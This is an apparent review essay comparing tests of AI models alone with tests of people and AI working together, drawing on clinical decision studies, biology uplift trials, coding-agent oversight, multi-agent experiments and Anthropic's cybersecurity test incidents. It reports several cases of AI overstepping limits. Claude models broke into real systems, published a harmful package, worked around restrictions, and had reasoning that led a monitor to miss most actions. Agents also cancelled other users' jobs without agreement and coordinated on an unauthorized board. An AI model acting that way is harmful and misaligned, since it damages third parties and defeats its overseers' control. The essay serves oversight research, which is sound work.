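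Adding the annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, although they might have protected participants by drawing attention to data that contradicted a wrong prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". On their own, the annotations helped and misled people in much the same way as the predictions, but less.

When nurses and the algorithm were tested together, a misleading prediction led participants to misjudge patients they would otherwise have found easy. Separate tests would probably have suggested that the nurses would catch the algorithm's mistakes, because they would have shown the algorithm performing impressively but misjudging some patients, and the nurses handling some of those same patients with ease.

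An average would also have hidden the problem. If $f_k$ is the share of patients at level $k$ of AI performance, and $g_k$ is how much the AI changes the nurses' performance at that level, the average change is

$$\bar g = \sum_k f_k\, g_k$$

Suppose that 90% of predictions are as good as the best in the experiment and 10% are as bad as the worst. The midpoints of the two ranges are a 60% improvement and a 108% decline, so the average change is $0.9 \times 60 - 0.1 \times 108$, an improvement of about 43%. A hospital that saw only this average would not know that its nurses had stopped recognising one emergency in ten.

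However, a hospital can't decide whether to install the score from the range alone. On these figures, the average gain disappears only when about 36% of predictions are misleading, although a hospital should set a much lower limit if a missed emergency does more harm than an unnecessary visit. Because the ten patients were hand-picked, they can't show how common misleading predictions are. To find that out, the hospital has to run the algorithm on thousands of ordinary records. It therefore needs the test of the algorithm to get $f_k$ and the joint test to get $g_k$.

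The large number of participants doesn't make up for having just ten patients. Only a few of those patients had the most misleading predictions, and different patients might have produced larger or smaller losses. About 97% of the participants were students, and none could see the patients in person. Woods has argued for judging people and machines together since 1985 and helped to develop Joint Activity Testing in 2020, so results from other research groups are more useful here than another experiment from Ohio State.

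### Doctors with an AI that gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI breaking down. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call all 48 physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its advice by hand so that it was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten, and never in the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound.

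Schlicker and colleagues showed half their participants the AI's advice before they answered. The other half had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. This second approach is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think a problem through for themselves before they rely on a machine, and the researchers expected it to help.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed. The paper proposes two standards for human oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block participants missed the first standard, because the AI alone was right 90% of the time. In the other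 three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided, so they missed the second.

Cognitive forcing showed no sign of the expected benefit. In the last block, people who had answered before seeing the advice got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. This doesn't show that forcing does harm, because judging by the published spread of scores, a gap of this size between two groups of 24 could be due to chance. The people who answered first also seem to have doubted themselves sooner than they doubted the AI. As the AI got worse, they became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers stayed about as accurate.

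Some of this was reasonable, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor gets 80% of recordings right and believes that the AI gets 96% right. If their errors are independent, the doctor should expect the AI to be right in

$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.2}{0.96 \times 0.2 + 0.04 \times 0.8} \approx 0.86$$

of the cases where they disagree. Giving way is then the sensible choice in any single case. The warning sign is how often they disagree. An AI that was 96% accurate would disagree with this doctor on about two recordings in ten, while one that was always wrong would disagree on eight.

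Few people keep count of how often they disagree with an AI, but software can. A hospital that makes doctors answer before seeing the AI's answer has a record of every disagreement, so it could raise an alarm when the rate jumps, even if answering first doesn't improve the doctors' own judgement. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to spot a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once.

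An earlier experiment with mammograms suggests that experience gives some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with advice that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. This is some evidence against the Ohio State group's view that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes. It also suggests that the group's students may have been easier to mislead than senior nurses would be, though senior nurses would probably be misled sometimes too.

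### When doctors can see the outcomes

Nobody told the participants in these experiments whether their answers were right. Doctors might do better if they could see what happened to each patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026).

Each doctor met 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of all treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately, and at the end they rated the drug's effectiveness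 for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: effectiveness rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug does nothing: effectiveness rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

In both experiments the doctors believed in a difference that did not exist. In the first, this belief led them to withhold a drug from many patients it would have helped. In the second, they also came to believe that a useless drug worked.

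The labels affected the evidence the doctors saw as well as the conclusions they drew. Doctors in the first experiment treated almost all the "highly sensitive" patients, so on average they saw only about three go without the drug, too few to judge how well such patients recover by themselves. But treated patients recovered at the same rate in both groups, and the doctors saw about 27 of them in the "highly sensitive" group and 17 in the other. This should have made them suspicious of the labels.

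It is less clear how much of this was due to the AI, because no group of doctors worked without labels or received the same labels from a senior colleague or a laboratory test. People often overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so some doctors would probably have believed in the second drug without AI. Vinas and colleagues also accept that following a classification may be a sensible habit for someone who knows nothing else about a disease. But the experiments show that access to outcomes isn't enough to correct a wrong label, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its staff will discover a faulty AI through experience.

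### Measuring how far people fall and whether they recover

The heart-sound experiment ended when the AI was at its worst, so it can't show whether the doctors would have adapted. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a *Resilience Stress Test* that follows people's performance after an AI becomes unreliable. "Resilience" here means how well a person maintains or recovers a specific kind of performance after a specific AI failure, which is narrower than its meanings in resilience engineering.

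The test starts with a baseline $q_0$, such as the share of patients a nurse judges correctly before the AI fails. Later performance $q_k$, measured over $K$ equal periods, becomes a fraction of that baseline, $p_k = q_k / q_0$. The depth of loss $D$ and the accumulated loss $L$ are then

$$D = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \min_k p_k\right), \qquad L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left(0,\; 1 - p_k\right)$$

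Suppose that the nurses on two wards judge 80% of patients correctly until an update makes their risk score unreliable:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Depth of loss | Accumulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 40% | 60% | 72% | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Ward B | 52% | 52% | 52% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Ward A did worse than Ward B in the first week, but its nurses worked out what was happening and lost less overall. A one-week test would have favoured Ward B.

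Many experiments mix a few pieces of wrong advice in with good advice. For these, Liu uses a simpler measure that includes only the cases in which the AI is wrong. It is the share of those cases that people got right after seeing the advice minus the share they got right before. If nurses were right about 30 of 50 such patients before seeing the score and 21 after, the change is $0.42 - 0.60 = -0.18$.

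Liu applied these measures to five public datasets covering 1,074 people. In a chess experiment, one group received advice that was right 80% of the time for 20 moves, then 20% of the time for the next ten. The share of good moves they chose fell from 70% to 21% in the first five moves after the change, then rose to 33%. This gives a depth of loss of 0.70 and an accumulated loss of about 0.62. The moves players picked before seeing the advice did not get worse in the same way, so the drop came from the advice.

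Three other datasets included occasional wrong advice:

| Task | People | Right before wrong advice | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51% | 34% | −17 points |
| Judging skin conditions | 223 | 51% | 44% | −7 points |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47% | 46% | −2 points |

In the art experiment, people who best resisted wrong advice also tended to do worse when the advice was right. A design that made everyone distrust the AI would therefore score well on resistance to wrong advice, so Liu wants researchers to report performance with good advice too. In the trip-planning experiment, people gave worse final answers on complex trips, but most of the difference was present before they saw any bad advice. Final answers alone could therefore overstate how much complexity made people vulnerable to it. The last dataset, with 249 people solving logic problems, included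 a tutorial that made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate but did not noticeably improve their final answers after wrong advice. A hospital therefore can't assume that teaching nurses to judge their own ability will protect patients.

The choice of baseline can make the results misleading. The chess players' baseline was their performance *with* good advice, so their drop from it combines the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice. If a nurse got 50% right alone, 80% with a good AI, and 50% again when the AI failed, the nurse's accumulated loss would be 0.375, although the bad AI had done no harm. A colleague who ignored the AI and got 50% throughout would have a loss of zero. Researchers can avoid this problem by also measuring how people perform with no AI, as Joint Activity Testing requires. Liu also developed the measures while looking at these datasets,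 so the measures still need to be tested in a trial designed around them in advance.

### Uplift trials

AI developers already study people and models together to assess the risk of misuse. An *uplift trial* compares how well people do a task with and without an AI. If the task resembles part of making a biological weapon, a large improvement is a cause for concern.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly gave 76 participants access to only the internet and 77 access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and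 OpenAI, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests turned off. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use a language model. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to rule out a large effect in either direction. On the easiest of the three tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

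People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with AI found the AI less helpful at the end than they had in the second week.

Results on computer-based tasks are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. Even so, the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

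One explanation for the contrast is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at the nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the chat logs and laboratory notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that this was only part of the answer. In one task, the manual work may have been less of an obstacle than the original records suggested. Those records showed that 56 people with AI had asked for the right materials and that 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had asked for several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

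The models had often given people the wrong plan. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better, so a new trial might well find more uplift. Hong and colleagues' result is reliable evidence about mid-2025 models, but a developer shouldn't use it to argue that a current model is safe to release.

For decisions about misuse, a developer can also take a cautious shortcut and assume that a novice with the model's help could match the model's own score. If models usually do better alone than novices do with their help, the developer will usually overestimate the danger, which is the safer error but restricts some legitimate biologists. The hospital can't take a similar shortcut. The nurses in the Ohio State experiment did worse with misleading predictions than with no AI, so neither the algorithm's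 score nor the nurses' own sets a minimum for how well the two will do together.

### Cost, speed and realism

Tests with people are expensive. If every participant in Hong and colleagues' trial had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would have spent a total of 23,868 hours in the laboratory. At a hypothetical $30 an hour, their pay alone would have exceeded $700,000, excluding equipment. The Ohio State group acknowledges that its method is also slow and expensive compared with automatic tests, and that it requires considerable expertise. A study with 20 to 30 nurses costs much less, but it can detect only fairly large effects.

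They are also slow for an industry that releases new models every month or so. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Schlicker and colleagues tested their last participant in May 2024, two and a half years before their paper came out. A company could act on its own results before publication, but eight weeks of laboratory work would still be too long to repeat for every release.

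A hospital doesn't have to repeat every test after an update. The heart-sound experiment used hand-edited advice, so newer models can't make that advice obsolete. Doctors' responses to wrong advice could change, but probably more slowly than the models do. A hospital could therefore measure once how its nurses respond at each level of AI performance, then use an automatic test to find out how often each new version performs at each level. In the earlier example, if an update cut misleading predictions from 10% to 5%, the average improvement would rise from 43% to about 52%, and the hospital could calculate this without testing its nurses again.

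This saves a lot of time, but it assumes that nurses will keep responding to the AI in the same way. If the AI makes fewer mistakes, nurses may check it less, and a newer model's mistakes may be more plausible. The hospital should repeat the joint test whenever the error rate changes a lot or the screen is redesigned, and perhaps every year or two regardless. The approach works less well for a general chatbot, because a new version may change what people ask it to do.

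The participants in these studies often aren't the people who would use the AI. Nursing students stood in for nurses, and the online doctors' credentials were self-reported. In uplift trials, undergraduates may be a fair substitute for untrained people, but someone who wanted to cause harm might have a few years of training and far more than eight weeks to work. An average over 77 novices may also be a poor measure of what the two or three most able can do, and they are the ones a developer has to worry about.

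Artificial tasks are a harder problem. In the heart-sound experiment, half of all the advice was wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a system that bad for long. People who see so many mistakes might become more alert than they would be at work, so the experiment would understate the danger. Or they might give up and guess. Realistic error rates are impractical because if the AI is wrong about one patient in 100, each nurse would have to assess 1,000 patients to see ten mistakes. One compromise is to slip a few test cases into nurses' routine training over several months, pairing past patients whose outcomes are known with deliberately wrong AI scores. The mistakes would then be rarer, and no patient's care would depend on the nurses' answers.

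### Cheaper substitutes

A *simulated user* is a second AI model that plays the person. It can hold thousands of conversations overnight, and a developer can instruct it to forget a symptom, type badly or insist on the wrong diagnosis. Simulated users are good for finding faults in an assistant, such as a failure to ask about chest pain, but much worse for estimating how often real people would go wrong, because the developer decides how forgetful and trusting they are. In Bean and colleagues' medical chatbot trial, tests with simulated patients did not predict the real participants' failures.

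A developer could test simulated nurses on the same ten patients that the Ohio State students saw. If misleading predictions affected the simulated nurses about as much as the students, the developer could use them with some confidence to compare similar displays. There is no particular reason to expect that result, since a language model that reads the chart as text may not be influenced by a red bar. Even a good match would not show how misleading predictions affect a tired nurse on a night shift.

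Recorded conversations are a more realistic source of test questions because they contain users' real mistakes. A developer could send the messages that Hong and colleagues' participants wrote, including the confused ones, to each new model and check whether its first answer was right. This method can't test later answers, because nobody knows what the participant would have written in reply to a different first answer.

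Ordinary benchmarks would be a still cheaper test if their scores predicted what people can do with AI. In October 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia to study how well AI benchmark scores track real laboratory capability (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*). If they find a stable relationship, developers could reserve expensive trials for models whose scores are close to a threshold.

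Designers can also check a display against a list of principles before testing it on anyone. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew up 14 such principles, or heuristics, from a review of 120 articles. They revised the list after eight practitioners used an early version on five designs, and again after another 13 practitioners each rated two technologies against it, from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied).

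One of the heuristics is that the technology should be no more assertive than it needs to be. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays from those that only present data, through those that highlight or recommend something, to those that interrupt the user or take over. The nurse experiment fits this ranking fairly well, because annotations alone influenced people less than predictions did. This was true for both good and bad advice, so a less assertive display also loses some of the benefit of good advice.

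Another heuristic calls for the machine to explain how it reached its answer in the current case. The same experiment gives this heuristic much less support, since annotations barely helped nurses once a prediction was on the screen. A different kind of explanation might work better, but a designer who followed this heuristic would have little reason to expect nurses to catch more errors.

The last of the fourteen is probably the most useful for safety and the hardest to follow. It requires the display to show people how the machine's model of the situation is wrong, even when the machine cannot detect the error. On the ward, the screen might show the score beside the patient's heart rate for the past six hours and mark the readings used to calculate it. A nurse could then see that the score was low because it left out the last two hours of a steady rise.

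A designer could go through the list of heuristics in an afternoon and remove obvious faults before paying for a trial. Jalaeian and colleagues say that the heuristics still need testing in practice. Rayo said that a technology that does well on them "probably still isn't quite ready", and he does not offer them as a replacement for tests with people.

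## AI agents that work with little human involvement

Testing a person and an AI together is useful only if the person can still change the outcome. An AI agent may run commands, change files and send messages for hours before anybody looks, so testing the model alone seems the obvious choice.

### The case for the model as the unit

A general-purpose model has no fixed user, so its developer could never test it with every group. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions that agents took through its customers' software, and almost half were for software engineering. Even so, trials with programmers would have covered much of what these agents were doing. No other field made up more than a few per cent, so it would still be hard to test with every other group, such as staff in hospitals and law firms.

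A limit on dangerous capabilities also has to hold whoever the user is. If $h(u)$ is the harm that user $u$ could do with the model's help, and $H$ is the most that the developer will tolerate, the developer needs

$$\max_u h(u) \leq H$$

Volunteers in an uplift trial may fall far short of the most a model can do. Experts who push the model as hard as they can, with its safeguards off, will usually get closer. The best objection to testing the model alone is that a malicious user can bring other tools. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that attackers can combine models that are each safe alone to complete tasks that neither could do reliably. Developers should therefore test some combinations too, but this adds to the case for testing models, so the model-centric side seems to be right on this point.

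An agent can also work for a long time with nobody watching. In the cybersecurity tests discussed below, Claude models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without a human message. A user's good judgement offers no protection while the user is away. However, people still decided how long the agent would run, what it could access and whether anything would stop it, and a test of the model doesn't examine those decisions. Such long runs were rare in ordinary use, at least in early 2026. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (the stretch of work before the agent stops or the user interrupts it) lasted about 45 seconds. Only about one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 45 minutes, although Anthropic found that this 45-minute cutoff had nearly doubled in three months.

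A model's tendencies carry over into every setting where an employer uses it, however careful the staff are. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The cases had little impact, but they came from the company's own use of the model as well as from tests.

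A model's tendency to behave badly varies with the setting. When Anthropic's researchers re-ran part of an attack by Claude Opus 4.7 and added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model became much less likely to continue. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a model can also behave much worse in a team than alone. The rate a developer measures in one test is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in a very different setting, even if the ranking of models sometimes carries over.

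### How developers supervise coding agents

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives the approval rate as 93%. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 95% of requests are harmless, someone who approves 93% could be refusing every dangerous one. A company needs to know what share of the dangerous requests its developers refuse, but it can't learn this from an approval log, because nobody has marked which requests were dangerous.

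In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review may not catch a harmful action, since an agent that reads a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code. However, the 61% includes people who did this for only one type of action, and approving requests to read ordinary files without close review may be sensible. More worryingly, developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but a survey can't show whether this explains the difference.

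People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In the Claude Code data, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic attributes both increases to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

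Experienced users may plausibly interrupt a larger share of turns because they watch the agent more closely, but longer turns alone could produce much the same numbers. If a user has a 1% chance of interrupting in any minute, a five-minute turn has about a 5% chance of an interruption and a nine-minute turn about 9%. So if experienced users set longer tasks, they will interrupt a larger share of turns even if they are no more alert. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

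The reasons people give for stepping in also have little to do with safety. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Wu and colleagues' respondents stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose a poor approach or changed more than they had asked. A developer can be good at keeping an agent on task and still miss a dangerous command.

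Users make many of their corrections after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of logs from real coding sessions, reports that users interrupted only 3.5 to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. Pushing back afterwards works for a badly written function but not for a deleted database. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0 to 3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. The two samples differ, so it's hard to say which is more typical, but a company shouldn't rely on the agent to ask.

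People are also less involved when the agent's task is more complex. In the data from Anthropic's customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not check the underlying records by hand.

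Counts of approvals and interruptions leave out the supervision that happens before an agent starts work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers start overseeing agents when they configure them and plan the work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a cycle of planning, monitoring, reviewing and correcting, after which some developers update the standing instructions for the next task. A developer who bars the agent from the customer database before it starts may rarely interrupt it and still supervise it well.

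Some companies now use a second program to check the agent. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocked actions in a row, auto mode asks the user. The user therefore sees far fewer requests, and presumably more of them deserve attention, but finding out whether people do pay more attention would require testing the person and the AI together. The programmer Simon Willison considers auto mode better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

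### One set of incidents, two explanations

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it.

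A model-centred explanation starts with how the models handled the evidence they had. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing its environment as simulated. Anthropic withdrew that reading in September. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to judge the systems real.

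Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but kept going in most of the re-runs.

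Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Every model faced the same set-up, so an account of the set-up can't explain the difference. (The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in the copy was true, so the 30% may say little about real systems.)

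An explanation that treats the people and the AI as one unit starts with the people who ran the tests. Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The prompt stated that Claude had no access, rather than telling Claude not to use the internet, and it set no limits on where to search. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Nobody was monitoring these runs live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its monitoring had missed third-party evaluations in particular.

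The joint account also explains the delay in finding the incidents. The earliest of the first three dated from April, but Anthropic didn't start looking until about three months later, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. Anthropic had found all three by the next day. The two affected organisations that it reached first hadn't noticed anything either.

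The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and did not come to light until August. Between those dates, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. METR agreed, but wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January break-in happened in a test rather than in public use, so it doesn't contradict that record. But because it took months to come to light, it shows that the value of a clean record depends on how good the monitoring is.

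The organisation's choices also partly explain the model's tendencies. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on early forms of tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. It trained another without those tasks and also penalised unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Testing the finished model could reveal its recklessness, but not that a preference for fewer questions had helped produce it.

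The two accounts fit together in a simple product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{open}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{open}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{acts})$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 test runs have an accidental connection. A model that acts harmfully in 80% of those 10 runs causes eight incidents, and one that does so in 30% causes three. A monitor that stops nine in ten attempts would cut the eight incidents to about one, and sealing every connection would prevent them all.

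But the last two terms are not independent, because a monitor's effectiveness depends on the model it is watching. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. It would have flagged about 50% of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as unreal. With that reasoning removed, the rate for Mythos 5 rose to about 50%. Auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. A company that tested the model and the monitor separately could easily have missed this dependence. Hollnagel and Woods were interested in joint effects of this kind, although here both parts are machines.

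Neither the set-up nor the model explains the incidents alone. The July account shows how joint analysis can go wrong. The faults in the set-up were real and easy to find, which made it easy to excuse the model. Better isolation would probably have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic believes, but it would not have made Mythos 5 any less reckless. The model also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. However, Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe, and they had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its scope.

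The two explanations also lead to different fixes. Anthropic has expanded its alignment training and added tests for these behaviours. It has also asked partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, phrase limits as instructions and monitor runs live. An organisation that uses someone else's model can take most of these precautions but cannot make Anthropic's changes to training and testing.

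### Several agents

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved one copy of Claude working alone. In the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July, agents coordinated for several days on an unauthorized message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Testing an agent alone can't show how it will behave when working with other agents.

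Srinivasan and colleagues compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With 28 sepsis patients in 100, the program would have to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each and discharge the other 73 at $500 each, for an average of $1,445.

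With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But in a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a developer can't predict a team's behavior from that of one agent, or even from how a team of the same agents did on another task.

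Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, most likely because of diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing sick patients, and try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. The agents mostly stayed within their assigned parts, as developers train them to do and as one would have wanted Mythos 5 to do, but in a team this meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

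Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification first and to give one programmer authority over the whole system's safety, including the power to change anyone's files. On average, this more than closed the gap on the sepsis task.

The results are uncertain, partly because the AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour knew how each run had ended, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The experiments also used only Anthropic models and treated the single agent's choice as the right one, even though a team that catches fewer cases and stays closer to the budget has followed one of its two instructions.

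Those agents shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user and had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared teams with a single coordinator that served every user. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other:

| What the users shared | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user |
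|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In the budget task, the share of agents that ever acted fell as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In a fourth task, where agents made group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached its working context when it ordered.

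The comparison somewhat favours the coordinator, because it sees everyone's request at once. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, although the coordinator apparently didn't get those instructions. For the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs that had failed. With nothing changed, 46% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded. This rose to 73% when the platform refused to place an order until the agent had read its messages, a fix that requires no change to the model or to what the user does.

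Some differences did come from the models. In the budget task, agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been agreement, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. A developer would want to know how its model behaves in this respect, but could find out only by testing it in a setting shared with others.

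Groups can also fail even when every member behaves reasonably. Suppose ten agents choose between two services that can each handle five requests, and each agent picks either service half the time. If they choose independently, about 8.8 requests succeed on average. If they all respond to the same signal in the same way, they all pick the same service and only five succeed. A test of any one agent would give the same result in both cases. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar experiment with groups of nine. Two models received the same set of inputs and chose each service at nearly the same rates, but group performance differed markedly depending on whether members shared an input.

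These groups may also include people. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a route-choice experiment in which mixed groups had lower total costs than agent-only groups. But when agents held nearly half the seats or more, their costs were higher than the people's. A low average cost for the group could therefore hide a loss for anyone who had delegated their journey to an agent.

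### Choosing the unit

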